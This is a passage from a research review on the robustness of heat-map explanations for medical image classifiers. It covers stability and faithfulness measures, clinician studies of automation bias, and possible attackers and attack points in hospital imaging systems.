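In other cases the explanation method is clearly at fault. Subhash and colleagues describe a test by Kindermans and colleagues that adds the same constant to every pixel without affecting the output. Suppose a network expects brightness values from 0 to 1, and engineers adapt it to accept values from −0.5 to 0.5 by adding 0.5 to every pixel before the first layer. The rest of the calculation is identical, so the plain gradient map doesn't change. But input times gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so the score of a mid-grey pixel with a gradient of 1 drops from 0.5 to 0. The network relies on that pixel as much as before, so the change comes from the method alone.

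### Comparing the map with the network's response

Kiourti and colleagues propose judging stability only on images that the network itself treats as similar. They call their measure output similarity-based robustness (OSR):

OSR(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖₂

over images x̃ with |S(x) − S(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

S is the score of the predicted class before the network converts it to a probability. Lower values of OSR are better. To find suitable images, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image generator on about 1,500 copies of each original. This training takes about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

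Kiourti and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each time with a well-trained network and one whose training they had cut short. The two chest X-ray networks were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both, whereas an older stability measure ranked guided backpropagation third on one and last on the other. They conclude that OSR assesses the explanation method more objectively, regardless of how good the network is.

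There are three problems with this:

- Two images can get the same score for different reasons, as in the two-pixel example. OSR then counts a correct change in the map against the method, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent.
- The limit in their examples, δ = 5, is generous. A drop of 5 in the score divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148 if the other classes' scores stay the same.
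- The formula doesn't adjust for the size of a method's scores. Dividing them all by ten would leave the picture on the screen unchanged but improve OSR tenfold, so the constant ranking may partly reflect which methods produce small numbers.

Subhash and colleagues describe a measure by Agarwal and colleagues that comes closer to answering the question. It divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the values that the network's hidden layers compute. If an attack changes the map by 60% and the hidden values by 50%, the ratio is 1.2, so the map has changed roughly in proportion to the network's computation. If the hidden values change by only 2%, the ratio is 30, and the explanation method is more likely to be at fault. The measure is imperfect because some changes in the hidden values don't affect the diagnosis. But the chest X-ray attack experiments compared only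 maps and predictions, which isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

### What a clinician needs

It may not matter to a clinician whether the heat map or the model is at fault, because a correct map of an unstable network can mislead as much as an incorrect map. Subhash and colleagues want explanations to be stable because users often assume that an explanation for one image also applies to similar images. A radiologist who sees heat on a nodule will conclude that the software flagged the nodule as suspicious, and won't expect the heat to move to the shoulder if every grey level changes by one or two.

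Even without an attack, a map that is correct for one exact image may show little about what the diagnosis depends on. In the two-pixel example, covering the tumour pixel lowers the score only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the score then depends on the corner pixel. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 15% would give the tumour and corner pixels about 0.52 and 0.48 before the attack, and 0.48 and 0.52 after it. That map changes little under the attack and shows that the network can use either pixel.

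Subhash and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of averaging made maps both more stable and more faithful. But Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity, their measure of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were less robust but had higher fidelity.

Kiourti and colleagues measure fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checking whether the drop in the model's score matches the pixels' total importance. This favors methods that estimate each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline over SmoothGrad, which averages slopes. On chest X-rays, each group also covered only 1,500 of about 150,000 values. The result is therefore weak evidence for a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness, which the researchers raise only as a question.

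### A map that never changes

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight explanation methods on chest X-rays with a fixed map for each condition, identical for every patient. They made each fixed map by averaging the expert outlines of pneumothorax, or the boxes drawn around pneumonia, from their training and validation images. They then scored the fixed maps and each method's maps against the outlines and boxes on new X-rays, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the heat covers most of the finding and little else.

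| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average picture for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed picture beat seven of the eight methods. For pneumothorax, it was significantly better than four methods, and only XRAI was significantly better than the picture. Both diseases are more common in some parts of the chest, so a picture of the usual place often overlaps with the disease. An explanation attack could not move the picture, but the picture contains no information about the individual patient or the network.

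A stable heat map is therefore useful only if it also responds when the prediction changes. Subhash and colleagues point out that a strict limit on how fast a map may change also stops it from reacting to small image changes that alter the prediction. They recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping them faithful to the model.

Some real methods also respond too little to changes in the model. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* replaced the weights in the last block of its networks with random numbers. The predicted class changed for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from LeGrad, an explanation method for transformers, still had a correlation of more than 0.93 with the originals.

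### Four tests that share a name

Researchers use "robustness" for at least four different tests, and in one of them a good heat map should change.

| Test | What changes | What a good heat map does |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation attack | The image, through a change computed to move the map | Stays the same if the network still relies on the same features |
| Ordinary noise | The image, through random noise, compression or blur | Stays the same if the network still relies on the same features |
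| Retraining | The random weights that training starts from | Stays the same if the new network learned the same features |
| Weight randomisation | The learned weights, which random numbers replace | Changes |

A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Grad-CAM++, for example, withstood image degradation better than it withstood an attack. The terms "degradation" and "attack" are also easy to confuse. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* refers to scans with slight random noise as "attacked" images, although nobody had searched for a harmful change.

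Training the same network design twice on the same data can produce different weights but similar accuracy. Arun and colleagues did this for each disease and compared the two networks' maps. XRAI's maps were the most alike, with an SSIM of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad's were the least alike, at 0.18 and 0.27. Low similarity can mean that the method is unreliable, or that the two networks learned different features and the maps correctly show this.

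High similarity between maps doesn't prove that they are right either. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes researchers who trained the same model ten times and found LRP and guided backpropagation the most consistent. Yet LRP did badly on the brain scans where they knew which regions mattered. An error built into the explanation method can recur in every training run.

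The best case for retraining tests comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026). The researchers applied seven measures of explanation quality to eight explanation methods, using brain MRI scans from two large research collections. They compared the measures with local differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgements. Many widely used measures barely correlated with this clinical evidence, and the network's design often distorted them. Only the one they call "Robustness", which measures how stable the maps are across random starting weights, performed well throughout.

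The measure compares maps from differently trained networks, not maps of original and altered scans, so this result does not show how the maps respond to attacks. Ten networks could give the same map for a scan, and all ten maps could still move after the same invisible change. The clinical evidence shows where the brain differs, which may not be what the network used, so agreement with it is stronger evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful to the network.

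Adebayo and colleagues used a test called **weight randomisation**. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so its maps should no longer resemble the trained network's. Arun and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays. A method passed if the similarity between its maps before and after randomisation fell below the average similarity between its maps of different patients from the trained network.

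Five of the eight methods failed this test on pneumothorax, and two, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, failed it on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both collections, even though it was the most repeatable method and the best at locating disease. One likely reason is that the image regions it ranks don't depend on what the network has learned.

Studies often disagree about which methods pass:

- Guided backpropagation passed in both of Arun's experiments, although it had done badly in Adebayo and colleagues' test.
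- Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, tested six methods on X-rays of the arm, shoulder and hand. XRAI passed, and only Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad failed.
- *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, found that maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation still had some correlation with the originals after full randomisation.

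Passing this test means little on its own. SmoothGrad passed it for pneumonia, even though its maps of the random network matched the pneumonia boxes better than its maps of the trained one did. The cattle study calls passing such a test "a weak guarantee", because a map can depend on the trained network and still miss the lesion.

### Off target without an attacker

Heat maps often miss the tumour even before an attack, in which case the attack has no heat to move off it. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer on mammograms and tested it on 748 women. They scored the heat maps with the pointing game, which checks whether the hottest pixel falls inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the cancer, with a tolerance of 15 pixels on a 512 × 512 image.

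Among the women with cancer, Grad-CAM was correct in 41% of cases, Grad-CAM++ in 30%, and Eigen-CAM, which highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps, in 35%. The network missed 31% of the cancers, but the scores were almost the same (41%, 31% and 36%) when Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers it had found.

The network's design may be part of the problem. It received the two standard views of each breast as two channels of a single input. A ResNet normally mixes its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM would produce one heat map for both views. The cancer usually appears in a different place in each view, so the map's hottest point often can't be right for both.

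On arm X-rays, Venkatesh and colleagues measured AUPRCs ranging from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI across the six methods. The radiologists averaged 0.816. Results from a single network are also uncertain. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between heat maps and expert outlines on chest X-rays varied substantially over five training runs that differed only in their starting weights.

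Heat maps have scored higher on other tasks. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports pointing scores of 0.863 and 0.778 for a method called NormGrad on two collections of images with quality problems. One collection consists of chest X-rays with foreign objects, which often have sharp edges and are probably easier to locate than a small cancer.

Heat in the wrong place, like heat that moves, can be the fault of either the heat map or the model. If a network recognises pneumothorax by the chest drain, a faithful map will lie partly outside the outlined air, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would penalise it.

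*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* describes an attempt to separate the two causes, using about 45,000 brain scans. To show why this was necessary, the researchers first applied several explanation methods to one network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. The LRP maps indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, in patients with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, while the SmoothGrad maps indicated that it relied on them less.

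They then trained networks on tasks where they knew which region held the answer. For example, they trained one to estimate the volume of the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, minus the part that measurements of other regions could predict. When they removed the caudate from the scans, the estimates became useless, so they counted any heat elsewhere as an error of the explanation method.

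LRP did badly by this standard because it often highlighted unrelated regions, and Grad-CAM did badly because it often missed the right one. Both did better than SmoothGrad on everyday photographs, although SmoothGrad had been the most reliable on brain scans. The researchers suspect that LRP's usual rules, which suit photographs, draw relevance towards high-contrast boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles.

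The removal experiment shows that the network depends on the caudate, but doesn't rule out that it also uses other regions. To estimate a volume with the influence of other regions subtracted, a network might have to use those regions too. Some of LRP's heat outside the caudate could then be correct. This probably doesn't account for all of it, because input times gradient, the simplest form of LRP, did well on the same tasks.

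## What harm could a misdirected heat map do in a clinic?

A heat map that highlights the wrong area harms a patient only if someone acts on it and no other check catches the mistake. Which checks could catch it depends on how the clinic uses the map.

### Choosing where to take a biopsy

Rasaee and Rivaz list finding a biopsy site as one clinical use of heat maps. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a breast ultrasound image malignant, but an explanation attack has moved the highlighted area from a 1 cm tumour to healthy tissue 3 cm away. A doctor who aims there takes a sample of healthy tissue. The pathologist correctly finds no cancer in the sample, and the tumour keeps growing.

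For this to happen, the doctor would first have to overlook the tumour. The change to the image is too faint to hide the tumour, and during an ultrasound-guided biopsy the doctor also watches the needle on a live, unaltered picture. Someone would then have to accept a pathology report that contradicts the software's diagnosis. A benign result from a suspicious lump normally prompts a second look and sometimes a second biopsy. Earlier scans that show the lump somewhere else would also raise doubts.

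A heat map matters more when the doctor can't see the lesion without help, as can happen on prostate MRI, but radiologists don't seem eager to rely on heat maps there. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. In one, ten radiologists reported low trust in heat maps for prostate lesions, mainly because the maps located the lesions poorly. A companion study found that the maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Many heat maps, such as CheXNet's, are also too coarse to guide a needle.

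### Accepting or rejecting a finding

Some researchers tell doctors to use the heat map to check the diagnosis. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a model that distinguishes phyllodes tumours, which can be malignant, from fibroadenomas, benign lumps that look similar on ultrasound. The researchers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lay beyond the tumour's edge or the map was mostly blue (cold).

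Trusting a diagnosis more when the heat map covers the disease is reasonable as long as nobody has tampered with the image. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* tested four algorithms for diagnosing colon polyps, and all four were more accurate when the heat covered more of the polyp. In *TrustNet*, a study of stroke detection on CT, the heat matched the damaged area when the model was right and was diffuse or misplaced when it missed a stroke, but the researchers looked at only six images.

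An explanation attack moves the heat past the tumour's edge while the prediction stays correct, so a radiologist who judges the prediction by the heat map doubts a correct answer. The phyllodes study gives some idea of how much harm this could do. The model found 92.3% of the phyllodes tumours, while one senior radiologist found 75.4% alone and 76.9% with the model's help. The radiologist gained so little from the model that a misdirected map could hardly have done much harm in this case, but it could do more if a radiologist relied on the model more.

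The reverse attack, which changes the diagnosis but keeps the heat on the lesion, passes the same check. The screen then shows "benign" over a malignant lump, with the heat where the doctor expects it. This is probably the more dangerous of the two attacks because the map makes a wrong diagnosis look reliable. For the patient to be harmed, the doctor would still have to accept that diagnosis despite the visible lump, the patient's history and any earlier scans.

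### Checking a model before buying it

Hospitals can use heat maps to look for shortcuts in a model they are thinking of buying. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, it is essential for physicians to examine a tool's explanations as well as its accuracy. The review mentions mammography models that had learned features specific to one manufacturer's machines and did worse on images from other manufacturers' machines.

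In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with pneumothorax, 80 already have a chest drain. A model that relies on drains finds 76 of these 80 patients, but only 8 of the 20 without a drain. It therefore finds 84% of all cases but only 40% of untreated ones. A faithful heat map would highlight the drains. If the map highlights the collapsed lung instead, the hospital may buy a model that misses most untreated cases.

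The most likely attacker is the seller, who controls the model and can retrain it to produce false maps. A map can also be false without anyone being dishonest, if the explanation method highlights edges in the image regardless of what the model has learned.

For patients to be harmed, the hospital's own testing would also have to miss the problem. A test on local patients without drains would reveal the 40% figure, whatever the heat maps show. A hospital that relies only on the seller's accuracy figures and example images lacks this protection.

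### How readily do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In the first two uses, the main safeguard is the clinician's own judgement, which can be influenced by what the software displays. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis, although the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computer-assisted pathology, research has not settled whether inexperience or time pressure consistently makes the bias worse.

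Radiologists can be much less accurate when an AI's output is wrong than when it is right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one was. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

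Clinicians also follow wrong advice from people. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy under either label. These two experiments tested wrong predictions or advice, so they don't show how a wrong heat map would affect clinicians.

The measured size of automation bias also depends on which AI answers count as wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had participants grade 50 images with AI help. Judged by the collection's original labels, they followed wrong AI answers in 15.6% of trials. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images reduced this to 11.4%, and replacing the original labels with an independent reference standard reduced it to 7.8%. The ambiguous images accounted for a disproportionate share of the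 over-reliance, and on such images a clinician's own reading offers the least protection against a wrong AI answer.

### Wrong predictions with revealing maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a heat map shows that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, and whether they then ignore its advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

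Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw image explanations. Without AI, average accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
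| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped slightly or not at all.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that paired wrong predictions with heat maps that were not misleading. The maps revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but participants mostly failed to use this warning.

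If clinicians overlook misplaced heat when a model's prediction is wrong, heat maps are less useful for catching faulty models. But clinicians may also overlook misplaced heat when the prediction is right, which would make explanation attacks less harmful.

### When the heat map itself is wrong

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of an explanation attack. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person reviewed 80 X-rays for which an AI had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Twenty came with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

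Three experienced radiologists had separately rated how correct each suggestion and each explanation was. This allowed Kayser and colleagues to look at cases where the two didn't match:

- The suggestion was correct but the map was poor, which is what an explanation attack produces.
- The suggestion was wrong but the map was good, which is roughly what a prediction attack produces if it leaves a convincing map in place.

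In these mismatched cases, participants who saw a heat map were 4.9% less accurate than those who saw only the suggestion. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of wrong predictions in the mammography experiment.

The estimate combines both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't show how much harm a poor map does when the suggestion is correct. It also compares slightly different sets of images, because Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays with heat maps using the ratings of the maps alone, but selected X-rays without an explanation using the average rating of all three explanation types. The poor maps came from ordinary Grad-CAM errors, whereas an attacker could make a map highlight a more believable wrong place.

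Written explanations were more persuasive than heat maps. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who read a written explanation were 6.2% less accurate than those who saw a heat map. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants who read it were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those who had no explanation. Misleading text may therefore be a bigger risk than misleading heat maps in newer systems that write their own explanations.

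In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers the heat map before the AI's diagnosis, which made the heat map's effect easier to isolate. The radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in 21 hospital X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. The AI model had done well in the laboratory but classified only 12 of the 21 correctly. The table shows the radiographers' accuracy on examinations with an abnormality.

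| | Before AI | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

The drop after the heat map was statistically significant for the two groups together. Students lost more than 12 percentage points, and they reported changing their minds after seeing a map 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Across all examinations, including normal ones, average accuracy barely changed, from 52.2% before the maps to 52.8% after.

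Rainey and colleagues did not rate whether each map was in the right place, so the experiment tested maps from a poor model, not necessarily misplaced ones. The conditions were also far from clinical, since each participant saw only three examinations and 43% used a phone. Answers about single images may also have been compared with a diagnosis for the whole examination, so someone who correctly saw no fracture in one view would be marked wrong if another view showed one. The later rise in accuracy is hard to attribute to the AI's diagnosis, because participants had seen every view by then.

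None of these experiments compared clinicians who saw a correct diagnosis with its original heat map to clinicians who saw the same diagnosis with a heat map that an attack had moved. This comparison would be fairly simple to run with existing attack software.

### Do heat maps change decisions at all?

A heat map can mislead clinicians only if they use it. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM maps during routine work with COVID-19 chest X-rays, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added, but the increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The explanations still led them to change some decisions, and 31% of those changes were wrong.

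*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found similarly mixed results. Of 13 studies of clinicians' performance with various kinds of explanation, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

Heat maps can do harm even when their average effect is zero. Kayser and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between the four conditions, because the explanations helped in some cases and hurt in others. An attacker would try to create the cases where they hurt.

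The most favourable result comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The maps were unusually good, with the hottest point on the lesion 91% of the time. But the radiologists always saw the maps on their second reading, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the images before.

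Researchers have seldom studied whether explanations prevent harm. Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review also describes a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The reviewers left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the heat maps by hand.

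### Who would gain from an attack?

Most motives researchers discuss for altering medical images involve money. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), by Finlayson and colleagues, points out that US insurers often require a specific test result before they pay for treatment. If software reads the test, a provider could alter the image to get that result. Drug companies could have a similar motive in clinical trials if an algorithm determines whether patients have improved.

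Healthcare fraud is common enough to make this plausible. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, cites a US case with 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, and losses of $1.6 billion. It also lists patients, insurers, rival companies and hostile states as possible attackers. Clinicians are especially well placed to carry out an attack because they often have access to both the image and the software's first answer.

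But nearly all of these attackers would want to change the prediction. An insurer's payment software reads the diagnosis and ignores the heat map, so moving the heat earns a dishonest provider nothing. A misleading map becomes useful only when a person looks at it, and there are a few situations where that could pay:

- A seller wants to hide a shortcut from a hospital that is evaluating its model.
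- A provider has changed the diagnosis and needs a convincing map in case the insurer asks a doctor to review the claim.
- A rival company wants a competitor's product to look unreliable, and moves the heat to absurd places while the diagnoses stay correct.

In a hospital that uses AI only to help its own doctors, the people who supply the images usually want the correct answer. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), which accompanies a later article by Finlayson's group in *Science*, suggests asking whether the person who sends data to an algorithm has different incentives from the person who runs it, and acknowledges that in many settings the answer may be "no".

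### Where could someone alter the image?

After a scan, the image typically travels over the hospital's network to an archive, which sends a copy to the AI software. The software returns its answer and the heat map for display. This route has weak points. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that imaging systems, including scanners, servers and viewing workstations, had the most security issues of any connected medical devices in use.

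The easiest way to mislead a doctor depends on where the attacker gets in.

| Point of entry | Easiest way to mislead the doctor |
|---|---|
| Scanner or archive, before the AI analyses the image | Make a faint change to the image, or add or remove a lesion |
| Copy on its way to the AI software | Change the copy, even visibly if nobody looks at it |
| AI software | Replace the classifier or the explanation method |
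| Heat map on its way to the screen | Replace the heat map |

Invisibly changing a scan to move its heat map is useful mainly to someone who can alter the image but not the software or its output, such as a clinician who uploads scans to an insurer's system. An attacker who could replace the finished heat map would not need to change the scan. The person altering the image must also know a good deal about the model or be able to query it many times, as AttaXAI does. A digital signature could expose changes made to an image after it is signed, but not earlier ones.

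Anyone who can alter a medical image can also add or remove signs of disease. Healthcare in Europe's *Fake images can fool cancer-spotting AI and human experts* describes a 2021 study in which researchers used a generative network to add cancers to mammograms or remove them. A cancer-detection classifier labelled 42 of 44 images with a cancer removed as negative, and 209 of 319 images with one added as positive. Five radiologists who tried to tell real images from fake ones were right between 29% and 71% of the time.

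Removing a tumour from a scan is a more powerful attack than moving the heat map, which leaves the tumour visible. Removal can mislead both the software and the doctor. An insurance reviewer who opens the scan to check a suspicious claim would also see the false evidence. However, someone who looks at the patient's older scans might notice that the tumour has suddenly disappeared.

### Is an accident more likely than an attack?

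The explanation attacks described above all took place in laboratories. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard University, wrote that adversarial examples in general had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild", but that can't rule out later attacks. An attack on a heat map would also be hard to recognise, because the diagnosis stays correct and a strange map can have many causes other than an attack. The lack of a documented patient injury in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

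Accidental errors in heat maps are much easier to show. JPEG compression can noticeably change a map without lowering the model's overall accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that explanations may also get worse when a hospital's scanner or imaging protocol differs from the one in the training data. Rainey and colleagues' model performed poorly on hospital images, which shows how much worse a model can do in a clinic than in the laboratory.

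On Cerekci and colleagues' mammograms, Grad-CAM's hottest point missed the cancer in 59% of the women with cancer, although no one had tampered with the images. An attack that succeeded on every image could misplace at most 41 more maps per 100 of these women, and a real attacker would probably alter only a few images. Accidental errors are therefore almost certainly the larger problem in everyday image reading.

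Frequent errors may even make an attack less effective, because clinicians learn not to trust the maps. Participants in Kayser's study ranked the model with heat maps last and estimated that it was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although both were equally accurate.

Counting misplaced maps leaves out some of what makes an attack dangerous. An attacker can choose the patient and aim for a believable wrong place, while an accident may put the heat somewhere absurd. Accidental errors can also be a warning when they occur with wrong or uncertain predictions, as they did for the missed strokes in *TrustNet*. When an attacker has moved the heat, its location doesn't indicate whether the prediction is right.

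## Do reviews and regulators require explanations to be robust?

Reviewers of explanation methods for medical images often write that heat maps should be robust, but few mean robust to a deliberate attack. Only one of four reviews published since 2023 recommends testing for this. No EU or US rule explicitly requires it, although some wording in the EU's AI Act could cover heat maps.

### What reviewers mean by "robust"

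The reviews differ widely in how they selected studies. Da Silva and colleagues picked 32 studies from 2020 onwards for their novelty and importance, and did not name the databases they searched. *Attribution-Based Explainability in Medical Imaging* (Alam, Zadeh and Sheikh-Akbari, 2025), a critical review, searched five services for papers from 2015 to 2025 and analysed 101. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* started with 272 records and kept 124 studies from 2019 to 2024. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* is a teaching article for radiologists and has no fixed set of studies.

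| Review | Meaning of "robust" | Explanation attacks | Basis for the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues | No definition | A warning about biopsy and resection | One laboratory experiment, plus reasoning about clinical use |
| Alam and colleagues | Several meanings, no definition | No mention | Assertion |
| *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* | Explanations hold up under noise, data changes and manipulation | Recommends tests | Mostly assertion |
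| *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* | No definition, but a warning that maps can fail on other scanners | No mention | Published evidence of failures without an attacker |

The 2023 survey by da Silva and colleagues contains the clearest warning about explanation attacks. Summarising Rasaee and Rivaz's experiment on breast ultrasound, they write that it could be very harmful if the apparent location of a cancer changed while its classification stayed the same, "especially in situations like biopsy and resection". (Resection is the surgical removal of tissue.) They are right to single out these procedures, because the location matters as much as the diagnosis.

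The warning is an inference, because the experiment involved no clinicians who acted on the maps. The danger is also less direct for resection than for biopsy. A surgeon usually operates after a pathologist has confirmed the cancer and more scans are available, so there are more chances to catch a misdirected heat map. Da Silva and colleagues do not mention attacks again in their list of the field's outstanding problems, which includes the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations and the number of private datasets.

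Alam and colleagues use "robust" for several unrelated qualities. They call LRP robust because it produces detailed maps, call SHAP (which averages a region's contribution over many combinations of regions) robust to complex interactions, and describe the performance of a classifier for diabetic eye disease as robust. None of these qualities protects a heat map from an attack, which can move a detailed map as far as a coarse one.

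They also recommend numerical tests, which they associate with robustness and stability. In the deletion test, for example, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the model's confidence falls. In the insertion test, they add those pixels to an empty image and measure how fast the confidence rises. Both tests check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model for one image. A map can do well on both and still change completely when every pixel changes by one or two grey levels.

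### The one review that recommends attack tests

*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* has the most demanding definition. A robust system must keep giving accurate predictions and reliable explanations under noise, changes in the data and deliberate attempts to manipulate its output. The reviewers recommend two tests of the explanation:

- Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the image, and measure the ℓ2 distance between the old and new maps.
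- Make an adversarial change of at most 5% in pixel intensity, and check whether the explanation stays consistent.

If the 5% refers to the full brightness range, a pixel can change by nearly 13 grey levels. This is more than six times the limit of 2 grey levels (2/255) in Repetto and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, so a map that passed would have withstood a fairly strong attack.

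But the recommendation doesn't specify the goal of the attack. The tester would need an explanation attack, which changes the map but not the diagnosis, because the map should change when an ordinary prediction attack changes the diagnosis. The reviewers also don't specify what score an explanation needs to count as consistent under attack.

They do give a limit for the ℓ2 distance, which should stay below 0.3 for models still in development. This limit means little unless testers also agree on how to scale the maps. Suppose a map's values add up to 1, and all its heat lies in a square of 10 × 10 pixels, so that each of those pixels has a value of 0.01. If an attack moves the whole square to the opposite corner, 200 pixels change by 0.01 each, and the distance is

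√(200 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.14

The map passes easily, even though all the heat has moved. With a different scaling, the same limit is far too strict. If the values run from 0 to 1 on a 224 × 224 pixel image, adding 0.0014 to every pixel gives a distance of 0.31, and the map fails because of a change nobody could see.

The reviewers' advice for particular clinical situations is also inconsistent. For emergency scans, such as those for suspected strokes, they name robustness as a main concern but recommend judging explanations by the deletion test and by how long the software takes to produce them, neither of which measures robustness. For mammography screening, they leave robustness out. For difficult diagnoses, such as the subtype of a brain tumour, they ask for a "robustness score" above 0.85 but give no formula for it.

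The evidence behind these recommendations is thin. The reviewers cite no study for their most striking figure, a change of more than 40% in maps from LRP and guided backpropagation, and the figure doesn't appear in their table of studies that evaluated explanations. The review shows signs of carelessness elsewhere, since its yearly numbers of included studies add up to 110, not 124.

The search may also have missed the most relevant experiments. Its keywords were "medical image segmentation" and terms for explainable AI. Segmentation means outlining a structure in an image, whereas the attacks on chest X-rays and breast ultrasound targeted classifiers. The reviewers intended to cover classification too, but their search could easily have missed a paper that never mentions segmentation.

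Attack tests are still a reasonable idea. Jiajin Zhang's and Repetto's groups have shown that attackers can move heat maps on clinical images, which is a better reason to test than anything in the review.

### Caution based on evidence, but not about attacks

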